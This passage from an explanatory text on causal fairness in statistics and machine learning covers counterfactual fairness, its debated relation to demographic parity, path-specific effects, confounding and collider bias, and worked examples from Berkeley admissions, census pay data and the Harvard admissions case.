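3. Prediction: recompute the score, which gives 70 + 5 = 75.

The firm would have hired her if she had been a man, so its rule is not counterfactually fair, even though it never mentions gender. A rule that adds 10 points to women's scores gives her 75 in both worlds and is fair under this model. When a record doesn't determine U exactly, abduction gives a probability distribution for U, and the remaining steps use the whole distribution.

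Kusner and colleagues make the same point about ignoring the attribute with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges them. Write C = αA + βU for the preference for red and Y = γU for accidents, where U is aggressiveness. A linear regression of accidents on both colour and race gives

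Ŷ = (γ/β)C − (αγ/β)A = γU,

so the effect of race cancels out and only aggressiveness affects the price.

### The learning algorithm

Kusner and colleagues' general algorithm takes a causal model as given. For each person in the training data, it draws many values of U from the distribution that the model implies for that person's record. It then trains a predictor on these draws and any recorded variables that the protected attribute does not affect. For a new person, it averages the predictions over that person's draws of U. The averaged prediction is counterfactually fair if the causal model is right, because changing the attribute changes none of the predictor's inputs.

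Kusner and colleagues describe three increasingly ambitious levels of causal modeling. At Level 1, the predictor uses only recorded variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Level 2 adds unrecorded background variables that influence the recorded ones with some randomness. Level 3 assumes that each recorded variable equals a function of its causes plus an error term specific to each person, which the analyst can then calculate exactly.

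Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades, entrance exam scores, race and sex. They could not use Level 1 because they considered every available predictor biased. At Level 2 they assumed an unrecorded variable, knowledge, and at Level 3 they used what remained of each student's grades and scores after subtracting the part that race and sex predicted. The root mean squared error, roughly the typical size of a miss, was 0.873 for an ordinary model with all the variables and 0.894 for one without race and sex. It was 0.918 at Level 3 and 0.929 at Level 2, about 5% and 6% higher than for the model with all the variables. The evidence that the Level 2 and Level 3 predictions are fair is only as strong as the evidence for the assumed causal models. Kusner and colleagues also tested the two ordinary models for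 counterfactual fairness, taking the Level 2 model as true. Changing a student's race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the model without race and sex. Changing a student's sex made little difference.

### Same data, different counterfactuals

In the interview example, U could be assertiveness, which the interviewers reward in men and punish in women. A man's score is then 70 + U and a woman's is 60 − U. If U is distributed symmetrically around zero, this double-standard model gives each gender the same distribution of scores as the earlier penalty model. In both models, men's scores centre on 70 and women's on 60, with the same spread, so no one could distinguish the models using interview records, or even an experiment that assigned gender at random.

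But the two models give different results for the woman who scored 65. Under the double standard her U is −5, and as a man she would also have scored 65, so the firm would have rejected her either way. Under the corrected rule, which adds 10 points to women's scores, the firm would hire her at 75 but reject her as a man at 65, so her sex now affects the decision.

These models are the two ends of a range. If scores are normally distributed, her expected score as a man is 70 + 5ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a person's score as a woman and their score as a man. The penalty model has ρ = 1 and the double-standard model has ρ = −1. Nobody observes both scores for one person, so we can't determine ρ from the data.

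De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives a drug-trial example of the same problem. Alice took a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5. De Lara gives two models that predict the same results for every possible trial, but if she had taken a dose of 6, her score would have been about 6.9 under one and about 12.6 under the other. He calls the choice between such models arbitrary and unfalsifiable but thinks it matters in practice, noting that French law recognises fairness only at the individual level. Kusner and colleagues concede the problem and call the untestable parts of a causal model conjectures.

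Some additional variables can narrow the choice. Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026), in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, study variables that are associated with U but do not affect the outcome, such as an assertiveness questionnaire that the interviewers never saw. The questionnaire should predict interview scores in the same direction for both sexes under the penalty model and in opposite directions under the double-standard model. Their general test calculates everyone's U under a candidate model and checks whether U is unrelated to A among people with the same questionnaire result. On data from an HIV drug trial, the test clearly rejected a mirror-image model but could not distinguish between two standard types of model. A model that passes can still be wrong unless the outcome varies enough with the extra variables.

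### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

The rule that adds 10 points to women's scores satisfies demographic parity under both models, since the corrected scores of both sexes centre on 70 with the same spread. It is counterfactually fair only under the penalty model, so the two standards do not seem to be equivalent. However, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that they basically are, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites the equivalence as an established result.

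One half of the argument is undisputed. Suppose the protected attribute is independent of the background factors that the predictor uses. If changing the attribute would not alter the distribution of anyone's predictions, the two groups must have the same distribution of predictions, because they do not differ in anything else that affects them. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for the Berkeley case, assuming no confounding. Under these assumptions, a gap between the groups is enough to refute counterfactual fairness, although no data could confirm that it holds.

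This half also fails when there is confounding. Suppose the employer in the hiring example used a lottery that gave every northerner a 35% chance of a job and every southerner a 60% chance. The lottery is counterfactually fair, because group membership does not affect birthplace. Yet the employer would hire 40% of the protected group and 55% of the others.

The dispute is over the other half, the step from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity and declare its output to be the person's background factor. Their new predictor returns this factor. Parity makes the factor independent of the attribute, and the factor is defined so that changing the attribute does not change it. In the interview example, the woman's corrected score of 75 becomes her background factor, so her score would also have been 75 if she were a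 man.

Silva objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause. What the woman would have scored as a man depends on how the interviewers behave. His counterexample is a predictor that standardises each score within its group, (M − μ_A)/σ_A, where μ_A and σ_A are the group's mean and standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, this predictor satisfies parity for every value of ρ, but whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ.

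The dispute is over whether the analyst may choose the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter say their result is for someone who has a predictor but no causal model and is free to build one. They also acknowledge an earlier proof, by Nilforoshan and colleagues, that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is fixed. Silva has the stronger argument about the definition, because a causal model that anyone may invent places no constraint on a predictor beyond parity. But the data do not determine ρ, so a firm whose rule satisfies parity can often find a model under which the rule is also counterfactually fair.

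Rosenblatt and Witter also reran the law school experiment with two simple methods that take a student's position within their own group and assign the grade at the same position in the whole population. Their errors were 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Level 2 and 0.908 for Level 3. Level 3 was more accurate, but its predictions clearly violated parity because the error terms, which were assumed to be independent of race and sex, were related to both. The simple methods also preserved the ranking of students within each group, while Kusner and colleagues' algorithms changed it greatly. Silva finds that change unsurprising, since grades in these data are so noisy that even ordinary predictions rank students poorly.

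Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, assume that a student's underlying ability is independent of group and can be calculated from the student's record. They prove that counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to a stronger kind of parity, in which predictions have the same distribution in both groups at every level of ability. If a university admitted equal proportions of men and women but chose the ablest men and the least able women, it would satisfy ordinary parity but not the stronger kind.

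Their result depends on changing the counterfactual so that it keeps only ability fixed and redraws all other luck. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a university can satisfy ordinary parity by admitting only those women who faced few barriers. If barriers count as luck, such a university could also satisfy the stronger parity, as long as it admitted equally able women and men at equal rates, and the women who faced the most barriers would be no better off.

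### Requiring the same decision

A regulator can test counterfactuals directly when the decision-maker is software. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, imagine a regulator who must certify a bank's loan software. The regulator lists sensitive variables, such as gender, and allowed variables, such as salary, which the bank may use even though they correlate with gender. The software is fair if, for every combination of inputs, changing the sensitive variables while holding the allowed variables at their actual values never changes the decision.

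This definition requires the decision itself to stay the same, not just its probability, so one applicant's gain cannot offset another's loss. Chockler and Halpern can require this because they take all the inputs as known, whereas Kusner and colleagues have to infer U. Certifying the software for every conceivable applicant could take impossibly long, because a thousand yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. To check one real applicant's decision, though, the regulator only needs to run the software once for each setting of the sensitive variables.

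The test can miss proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a sensitive variable. If the software uses social media data on which religious holidays an applicant celebrates, changing the applicant's recorded religion does not change that data. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a separate check that inputs not on the allowed list reveal little about the sensitive variables.

The choice of allowed variables can change the result in either direction. In one of their examples, women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and the software approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity. Everyone gets a loan, so the software is fair with no allowed variables. But the software becomes unfair if the regulator allows salary, because changing a woman's gender then raises her impulsivity while her salary stays low, and the software refuses the loan.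 The total effect of gender was zero for every applicant only because its effects through salary and impulsivity cancelled out. Definitions based on causal paths separate these two effects.

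## How is a group gap split into direct, indirect and spurious parts?

To detect effects that cancel each other out, Plečko and Bareinboim split the raw gap into three parts. The indirect effect is the attribute's effect through the listed mediators, the direct effect is its effect that does not pass through them, and the spurious part is the portion of the gap that the attribute does not cause.

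### The standard fairness model

The standard fairness model is a causal diagram with boxes for the attribute A, the confounders Z, the mediators M and the outcome Y. Arrows run from A and Z to both M and Y, and from M to Y. A dashed two-headed arrow joins A and Z because unrecorded history may link them.

A box can hold many variables, and the analyst does not need to know how they affect one another, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the average effects are the same whatever arrows run within a box. But the analyst must put every variable in the right box, and must assume that no unrecorded factor influences two boxes, except that one may influence both A and Z.

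### Deriving the decomposition

Write Y(a, M(a′)) for the outcome a person would have if the attribute took the value a while the mediators took the values they would have had under a′. Y(1) is then the same as Y(1, M(1)). Three effects follow:

- total effect: TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]
- natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]
- natural indirect effect, from 1 to 0: NIE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(1)]

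The total effect is the same as the average causal effect. "Natural" means that each person's mediators take the values they would have had under a given value of the protected attribute, rather than one value that the analyst sets for everyone.

To split the raw gap, add and subtract E[Y(1)] and E[Y(0)]:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = TE + (E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y(1)]) − (E[Y | A = 0] − E[Y(0)]).

The two brackets make up the spurious part. Each compares the average outcome of people actually in a group with the average outcome the whole population would have if everyone belonged to that group. In the hiring example where region means birthplace, the employer hired 34% of protected applicants and would have hired 40% of all applicants had everyone been protected. It hired 64% of the other applicants and would have hired 55% of all applicants had no one been protected. The spurious part is therefore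 −0.06 − 0.09 = −0.15, which is the half of the raw gap that came from region.

The total effect splits in the same way, by adding and subtracting E[Y(1, M(0))]. The result is TE = NDE − NIE, and so

raw gap = NDE − NIE + spurious part.

The indirect effect enters in reverse because the direct effect ends at E[Y(1, M(0))]. Moving everyone from outside the protected group to inside it takes two changes. The direct effect covers the first, in which people receive the treatment given to the protected group but keep their old mediators. The second changes the mediators of people who already receive that treatment, and its effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))], or minus the NIE. A more obvious definition of the indirect effect would be E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)], which changes the mediators of people who still receive the treatment given to outsiders. That effect and the direct effect both start from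 E[Y(0)], so they need not add up to the total effect.

### An example in which the effects cancel

A hypothetical firm promotes staff based partly on their appraisals. Women are the protected group, there are no confounders, and the appraisal is the only mediator.

| Appraisal | Share of men | Share of women | Men promoted | Women promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
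| Weak | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Combining each set of promotion rates with each set of appraisals gives four averages:

| | With men's appraisals | With women's appraisals |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted at men's rates | 36% | 52% |
| Promoted at women's rates | 28% | 36% |

The firm promotes 36% of men and 36% of women, so both the raw gap and the total effect are zero. The direct effect is 28 − 36 = −8 percentage points. The NIE is also 28 − 36 = −8, and subtracting it from the direct effect gives the total effect of −8 − (−8) = 0. Women do better work, but the firm gives them less credit for it, which cancels the benefit.

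The obvious version of the indirect effect would be 52 − 36 = +16. Adding it to the direct effect of −8 would give a total of +8, which is wrong because a strong appraisal raises a man's chance of promotion by 40 points but a woman's by only 20. If the increase were the same for both, either version would give the correct total.

The direct effect can also be measured with women's appraisals instead of men's, which gives 36 − 52 = −16. This is the loss to the firm's actual female employees, since 52% of them would be promoted at men's rates. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two direct effects, and likewise the two indirect effects, which here gives −12 and +12. The average avoids favouring one direction, but the −16 is more useful to someone who wants to compensate the women.

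The cancellation can be exact for every individual, as with the loan software. In a salary example from Plečko and Bareinboim, women perform one unit better than they would as men, and a biased executive pays men one unit more for the same performance. Each employee's salary would be the same if their sex were different, so the pay rule is counterfactually fair even though the executive is biased.

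### Berkeley's departments

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell published the original study of Berkeley's 1973 graduate admissions in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). A widely reprinted table of the data covers the six largest departments:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
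| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

The raw gap is 14 points against women. Suppose that department is the only mediator and that there are no confounders. If each department had admitted men at the rate it admitted women, 52% of the men would have got in instead of 45%, so the direct effect is 7 points in women's favour. The direct effect is only 0.1 points if we use women's choice of departments instead of men's. Most of the difference between these two figures comes from department A, which admitted women at a much higher rate than men, and where 31% of the men but only 6% of the women applied. The indirect effect is 21 points against women if the direct effect is calculated with men's choice of departments, and 14 points if it is calculated with women's.

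On these assumptions, the table contains no sign that the departments as a whole treated women worse than men who applied to the same department. Whether that clears the university depends on why women applied where they did, which can't be determined from the table. If they simply preferred fields with more applicants per place, department choice may excuse the gap. That excuse is weaker if departments A and B discouraged women from applying, or if the university funded fewer places in the fields that women tended to choose. Bickel and his co-authors thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded fields, which would put much of the responsibility on society rather than on the admissions committees.

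### Which paths are permissible?

To judge whether a gap is unfair as well as decompose it, analysts have to say which causal paths are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, do this by labelling variables. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if the attribute can influence it along a path that contains no resolving variable. A proxy is a variable that stands in for the attribute, such as a first name, and should not affect the decision. A test for unresolved discrimination therefore treats paths as suspect by default, while a test for proxy discrimination flags only those that run through a proxy.

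Whether a mediator is considered a resolving variable or a proxy can greatly change how much of the effect someone objects to. In the example where the employer prefers southerners and landlords keep protected tenants out of the South, residence is a mediator. The total effect is −0.30, and the direct effect is −0.18 if protected applicants live where the others do. Someone who considers residence a resolving variable would object only to the direct effect, while someone who considers it a proxy for group membership would also object to the −0.12 that passes through residence.

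Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, label whole paths instead of variables. A path-specific effect is the change in the average outcome when the attribute changes along certain paths and keeps its old value along all others. They define discrimination as an effect along the paths that the analyst has judged impermissible. This lets an analyst judge two paths differently even when both pass through the same variable, such as education. The analyst might accept that education leads men and women into differently paid occupations, but object if an employer pays people in the same job more if they have the degrees that men tend to hold.

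The legal counterpart is the defence of business necessity. In Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure, the analyst first states whether business necessity covers the confounders, the mediators, both or neither. A direct effect always counts as evidence of disparate treatment. An indirect effect or a spurious part counts as evidence of disparate impact only if business necessity does not cover the variables that produce it. Edström, Barros and colleagues equate business necessities with resolving variables in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), but business necessity can cover a confounder such as age, whereas a resolving variable must be something that the attribute influences.

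Plečko and Bareinboim apply the procedure to 2018 census data on US government employees, among whom men earned $14,000 a year more than women. They treat age, race and nationality as confounders, and marital status, education and job information as mediators. The direct effect was $9,980 in men's favour, give or take about $1,000, and the indirect effect was $5,126. Their analyst decides that pay differences due to age, race and nationality are not discriminatory, so she does not test the spurious part. She does test the indirect effect, and so is not treating differences in education or type of work as a justification.

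Splitting a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts is sometimes too coarse. In an imagined lawsuit over the COMPAS risk score, a judge allows the software to use age, prior offences and the degree of the charge, but not gender or juvenile offences. Age and gender are both confounders, and prior and juvenile offences are both mediators. The spurious part (about 4 points) and the indirect effect (about 5 points) therefore each mix permitted and forbidden influences, so the analyst needs a separate figure for each variable.

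The data don't determine any of these labels. A causal model can show how much of a pay gap runs through education, but not whether an employer may pay for education that society distributes unequally. The same is true of the spurious part. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, women do better than men of the same age on an accountancy test, but female applicants are younger, and older applicants score higher. Each influence is about 14 points, so the two cancel out. Plečko and Bareinboim think this could be acceptable if women leave accountancy early by choice, but not if adverse conditions drive them out. The hiring records don't include women's reasons for leaving, and even if they did, whether those reasons should count against the employer would be a normative question.

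### When the records cannot give the split

The natural direct and indirect effects both depend on E[Y(1, M(0))], which nobody observes directly. No one's record shows the outcome of a woman treated as a woman but with the mediators she would have had as a man. If the standard fairness model is correct, however, ordinary records are enough to calculate the average:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ E[Y | A = 1, z, m] × P(m | A = 0, z) × P(z),

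where the sum runs over all values z of the confounders and m of the mediators. The formula gives people outside the protected group their own mediators and the protected group's average outcomes. This is how the figures of 28% for the promotions and 52% for Berkeley arose.

The formula fails when the mediator and the outcome share an unrecorded cause. Suppose a university admits 60% of well-prepared applicants and 20% of the rest, and ignores both gender and department. Half the men and half the women are well prepared. All the men and the well-prepared women apply to science, and the other women apply to arts. The university therefore admits 40% of men in science, 60% of women in science and 20% of women in arts. The true direct and indirect effects of gender are both zero, but an analyst without records of preparation would calculate a direct effect of 20 points in women's favour and an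 indirect effect of 20 points against them.

The same records could come from a university that did favour women in science and disfavour applicants to arts, so no amount of data would be enough to tell the two universities apart. The total effect is zero for both and can be estimated correctly from the records. The error comes from comparing applicants within a department, because department is a collider, affected by both gender and preparation.

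Some path-specific effects cannot be calculated from data even when there are no unrecorded causes. The analyst in the earlier example accepts the path from gender through education and occupation to pay, but rejects the one from education straight to pay. To isolate the accepted path, she has to let each woman's occupation respond to the education she would have had as a man, while her pay responds to the education she has as a woman. This requires knowing how the two levels of education are related in the same person, but only one of them is ever observed. Researchers call education a "recanting witness" in such a case because it has to reflect one gender in its effect on occupation and the other in its effect on pay, like a witness who changes their story. The analyst can avoid the problem by accepting or rejecting both paths together, or by making stronger assumptions about how education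 responds to gender.

### An automated analysis of census data

Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues implemented these formulas in a program called FairMind, described in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026). The user names the outcome, protected attribute, confounders and mediators. FairMind then computes the effects, and a language model writes them up for non-specialists.

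One example uses a revised version of the Adult data, a standard set of US census records that shows whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to earn less than that. The direct effect accounted for about 16 of those points, with education as the only confounder and weekly working hours as the only mediator.

The 16 points are an effect of gender only under strong assumptions. Gender must not affect education. If it does, education is a mediator, which is how Plečko and Bareinboim treat it in their census example. Also, no unrecorded factor, such as health or the age of a person's children, can influence both working hours and income. "Direct" here means only that the effect does not pass through working hours, so it would include an effect through occupation, which is not in the model.

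A second analysis of the same data by Berarducci and colleagues gave very different results. The confounders were native country and the person's relationship to others in the household, and the mediators were working hours and occupation. The total effect accounted for 0.5 points of the 17.4-point gap, and the spurious part for 16.8. The direct effect was −0.5 points, slightly in women's favour, and the indirect effect was 1.0 points against them. Almost all of the spurious part came from the relationship variable, and Berarducci and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial discrimination.

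That conclusion is hard to accept. The relationship variable includes the categories "husband" and "wife", so for most married people it also records their sex. A person's sex affects whether they are a husband, so the variable cannot be a confounder in the standard fairness model. The data also contain almost no female husbands to compare with the male ones. FairMind still produces a number because it adds imaginary records to avoid empty categories. Those records may also be why the raw gap, which should not depend on the choice of confounders, fell from 19 to 17 points.

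The first analysis has the more plausible diagram, but that does not make its 16-point estimate reliable. Choosing different confounders and mediators changed the direct effect from most of the gap to below zero, and the program could not detect that one choice was worse. Even with the right confounders and mediators, dividing the indirect effect among several mediators can depend on the order in which the analyst lists them. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the order does not matter if the model is linear and the mediators are independent of each other among people with the same attribute and confounders. Hours and occupation are unlikely to meet the second condition.

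### Attributes with many values

When the attribute has more than two values, as race does, Berarducci and colleagues compare each of two protected groups with each of three others and average the results. In the Adult data, the six total effects on income ranged from −12.6 to +9.5 points. Their simple average was 0.6, which hides large effects in opposite directions. For an ordered attribute such as level of education, they suggest measuring the effect of each step up the scale. The total effects of the steps add up to the total effect of going from the lowest level to the highest, but direct and indirect effects add up in this way only in linear models.

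Age is harder, because it can take so many values. Comparing every pair of ages from 18 to 70 would take 1,378 comparisons for each path. Edström and colleagues therefore replace the comparisons with derivatives, which measure how fast one variable changes with another. Along a path from age through prior offences to a risk score, they multiply the derivatives:

(change in offences per year of age) × (change in score per offence).

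If each year of age added 0.2 offences and each offence added 3 points to the score, the path from age through prior offences to the score would contribute 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points per year. A predictor is fair along an impermissible path if this product is zero at every age and for every person. Along a permissible path, each derivative must match the corresponding one in the real data, so that the predictor keeps the legitimate influence of prior offences. The derivatives measure direct and indirect effects but not the spurious part.

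The two requirements can conflict. Edström and colleagues consider an impermissible direct path from the attribute and a permissible path from another variable, and prove that a predictor can satisfy both requirements only if

∂²E[Y | causes of Y] / ∂m ∂a = 0.

The influence of the permissible variable m on the outcome must not depend on the attribute a. The invented firm violates the corresponding condition for a two-valued attribute, because a strong appraisal is worth 40 points to a man and 20 to a woman. A predictor that ignored gender would have to give the appraisal the same value for everyone, so it could not match both figures. Edström and colleagues describe their condition as a strong assumption in practice. Where it fails, they let the user choose how much weight to give each requirement.

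## Which variables should be adjusted for, and what must be assumed?

The two census analyses disagreed because they classified different variables as confounders and mediators. Estimating even the total effect requires classifying these variables correctly and making some assumptions that no diagram shows.

### Four assumptions

Consistency means that a person's recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the value of A that the person has, so that Y = Y(1) for anyone with A = 1. It fails when one label covers several treatments with different results. Khademi and colleagues regard the condition as trivially satisfied for protected attributes, and Makhlouf and colleagues think it typically holds because gender and race are intrinsic to a person. Rahmattalabi and Xiang are more cautious. If the files record two genders but the employer treats non-binary applicants differently from others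 with the same recorded gender, that label covers two treatments. An employer may also infer race from a name or from a postcode and react differently to each. The estimate is then an average over whatever cues the files contain. The caution seems justified, given that Spanish-speaking voters in the campaign experiment responded to a candidate's accent and hardly at all to his name. An analyst can check consistency only to the extent that the records contain finer categories than the analysis uses.

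The second assumption, no interference, is that one person's outcome does not depend on anyone else's attribute. Rahmattalabi and Xiang imagine a recruiter who has just seen three exceptional women. She may look more kindly on the fourth, or she may decide that she can't hire only women. A more common problem is a fixed number of jobs. The employer in the constructed hiring example hired 490 of 1,000 applicants. If he had only 490 jobs to fill, he could not have hired 55% of the applicants if none belonged to the protected group, and he would not have stopped at 40% if all of them did. The estimated effect of −0.15 would then be wrong as a prediction about changing everyone's membership, though it could still be roughly right for one applicant whose membership changed while everyone else's stayed the same. When the files show the order of applications, an analyst can at least test whether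 decisions depend on who came just before.

Overlap requires both groups to occur at every combination of confounder values, or 0 < e(z) < 1. In Rahmattalabi and Xiang's example, every woman in a hiring pool has a PhD and every man has only a master's degree, so nobody can separate the effect of gender from the effect of the degree. Overlap is the easiest of the four assumptions to check, because a table of the records will show which combinations lack one of the groups. Combinations in which one group is rare are allowed, but they make estimates unstable. Estimating the effect on the protected group requires only that every protected person have counterparts outside the group with the same confounder values.

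No unmeasured confounding means that among people with the same confounder values, the potential outcomes are unrelated to the attribute:

(Y(1), Y(0)) ⊥ A | Z.

This assumption is also called exchangeability, ignorability or unconfoundedness. In the hiring example, it means that northerners in the protected group would have done as well as other northerners if they had not belonged to that group. The data cannot confirm this, as Khademi and colleagues acknowledge, because it concerns outcomes that are not in the data. The analyst has to defend it with knowledge of how the records were created.

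### The adjustment formula

Given these assumptions, the average potential outcome follows from the records in three lines:

E[Y(a)] = Σ E[Y(a) | Z = z] P(z)

= Σ E[Y(a) | A = a, Z = z] P(z)

= Σ E[Y | A = a, Z = z] P(z).

The first line averages over the confounders. The second looks only at people who actually have A = a, which is legitimate if there is no unmeasured confounding, and overlap guarantees that such people exist. Consistency then allows us to replace their potential outcomes with their recorded ones. The derivation needs no interference from the start, since otherwise Y(a) would not stand for a single outcome. Subtracting the result for a = 0 from the result for a = 1 gives the adjustment formula:

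average causal effect = Σ (E[Y | A = 1, z] − E[Y | A = 0, z]) P(z).

This calculation gave 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15 in the hiring example. Replacing P(z) with P(z | A = 1) gives the effect on the protected group.

The formula yields a number for any Z with sufficient overlap, whether or not Z contains the right variables. Makhlouf and colleagues apply adjustment to 24 invented job applications:

| Job type | Women hired | Men hired |
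|---|---|---|
| Flexible hours | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Fixed hours | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The raw gap is zero. Each type of job drew half the applications, so adjusting for job type gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points in women's favour. Makhlouf and colleagues present this as the average causal effect. But they explain that most of the women applied for flexible jobs for family reasons, which suggests that gender affects the type of job people apply for. If so, job type is a mediator. If there are also no confounders, the total effect is the raw gap of zero, and the 12.5 points are a direct effect.

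The same mistake occurs in discussions of the Berkeley admissions data. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, by Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, says the data reveal confounding rather than discrimination, although choice of department is a mediator. Comparing admission rates within departments is still worthwhile, but leaving department unadjusted does not make the raw gap wrong.

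### What can confound sex or race?

A confounder of the effect of sex would have to be related to a person's sex without being a result of it, and few variables are. A child's sex depends on whether the father's sperm carries an X or a Y chromosome, which is close to a coin toss. It has almost nothing to do with the parents' income, schooling or region, except where parents selectively abort female fetuses. So in a register of everyone born in one year, the raw gap between women's and men's later earnings would be close to the total effect of sex, with nothing to adjust for. That effect would include whatever parents, schools and employers did in response to the child's sex.

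An employer's files cover a selected group, because sex influences who applies and who stays. Plečko and Bareinboim treat age as a confounder in their analysis of government pay, but girls and boys are born in nearly equal numbers every year. If the women in a workforce are younger than the men, the main reason must be that the two sexes joined or left at different rates. Adjusting for age may reduce the distortion from this selection, but those who stayed may also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

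Race, unlike sex, is not assigned at random at conception. A child's race depends on the parents' ancestry, which is also related to where the family lives, what it owns and what happened to earlier generations. Parental wealth is therefore a confounder, even if the parents are poor because employers discriminated against them, since the child's own race did not make them poor. Adjusting for parental wealth thus removes past discrimination against the family from the estimate. Someone who wants to count that discrimination as part of the injustice also has to look at the spurious part of the gap.

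Most of the variables that analysts call confounders are determined after a person's sex or race, so they may be affected by it. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) cites Blau and Kahn's finding that the gender gap in earnings among full-time workers in the United States is about 20%, and about 9% after adjustment for many characteristics of the workers and their jobs. A person's sex can affect their occupation, so adjusting for occupation removes the effect of any discrimination that kept women out of better-paid work. The 9% is therefore not simply a more accurate version of the 20%. The 20% is closer to the total effect of sex, but it is still incomplete because sex also affects who works full time.

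As with the biased interview scores in the earlier discussion of timing, the right label for a variable depends on when the "treatment" is supposed to happen:

| Variable | Sex, from conception | Race, from birth | Employer's perception of race on opening the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' wealth | Almost unrelated to sex | Confounder | Confounder, if the file shows signs of it |
| Education | Mediator | Mediator | Confounder |
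| Previous occupation | Mediator | Mediator | Confounder |
| Interview score | Mediator | Mediator | Mediator |

An analyst who adjusts for education may correctly estimate the total effect of an employer's perception of the applicant's race, but not the total effect of the race itself. Rahmattalabi and Xiang see no good option when the treatment starts at conception, because excluding every later variable leaves few to adjust for, and adjusting for later variables can give misleading estimates.

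### Two coins and a collider

Adjusting for a later variable can also create an effect out of nothing. Let A and U be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1. Let M = 1 if either coin is 1, and let Y = U. The four equally likely cases are:

| A | U | M | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A has no effect on Y, and the raw gap is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Among cases with M = 1, however, the gap is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If A = 1, U can still be 0 or 1, so Y averages 0.5. If A = 0, U must be 1 because M would otherwise be 0, so Y is always 1.

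Suppose M is a scholarship that goes to every member of the protected group and to every talented person outside it, and that Y, later success, depends on talent alone. Among scholarship holders, everyone outside the protected group is talented, but only half of those in it are. An analyst who compares only scholarship holders will wrongly conclude that membership of the protected group halves a person's chance of success. M is a collider, but the analyst cannot distinguish it from an ordinary background variable using only the records of A, M and Y.

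An analyst who had recorded U could avoid the error. Among people with M = 1 and U = 1, both groups always succeed, so the gap is zero. The error arises from adjusting for a variable that the attribute affects and that shares an unrecorded cause with the outcome. Many controls in discrimination studies fit this description, including job grades and performance reviews. Whole data sets can have the same problem, as when police records cover only people whom officers stopped.

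### The personal rating at Harvard

Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), an organisation opposed to racial preferences, sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian American applicants. The economists Peter Arcidiacono, hired by SFFA, and David Card, hired by Harvard, each analysed six years of admissions records. They disagreed mainly about whether to adjust for Harvard's "personal rating".

Harvard's admissions officers give every applicant a personal rating for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness, with 1 as the best score. According to the trial court's decision, *SFFA v. Harvard Findings and Conclusions* (2019), 22.6% of white applicants and 18% of Asian American applicants received a 1 or a 2. The difference was larger among applicants with similar grades and test scores. In the top academic tenth, excluding recruited athletes, the children of alumni and some other favoured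 categories, 29.6% of white applicants and 22.2% of Asian Americans received a 1 or a 2.

Arcidiacono later published his analysis with Kinsler, who had been a consultant for SFFA, and Ransom. It also leaves out the favoured categories, to which fewer than 3% of Asian American applicants belong. The main model covers 128,422 applicants and adjusts for about 350 characteristics. Card kept the favoured categories in, fitted a separate model for each year and added variables such as parental occupation. The court used his model with one change, allowing the effect of race to differ for disadvantaged applicants. These are the estimates of what being Asian American instead of white does to the chance of admission, in percentage points:

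| Analysis | Personal rating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap, without favoured categories | Not used | +0.24 |
| Arcidiacono and colleagues | Left out | −1.02 |
| Arcidiacono and colleagues | Included | −0.54 |
| Card's model as the court used it | Left out | Negative, well under 1 point, statistically significant |
| Card's model as the court used it | Included | Negative, well under 1 point, not significant |

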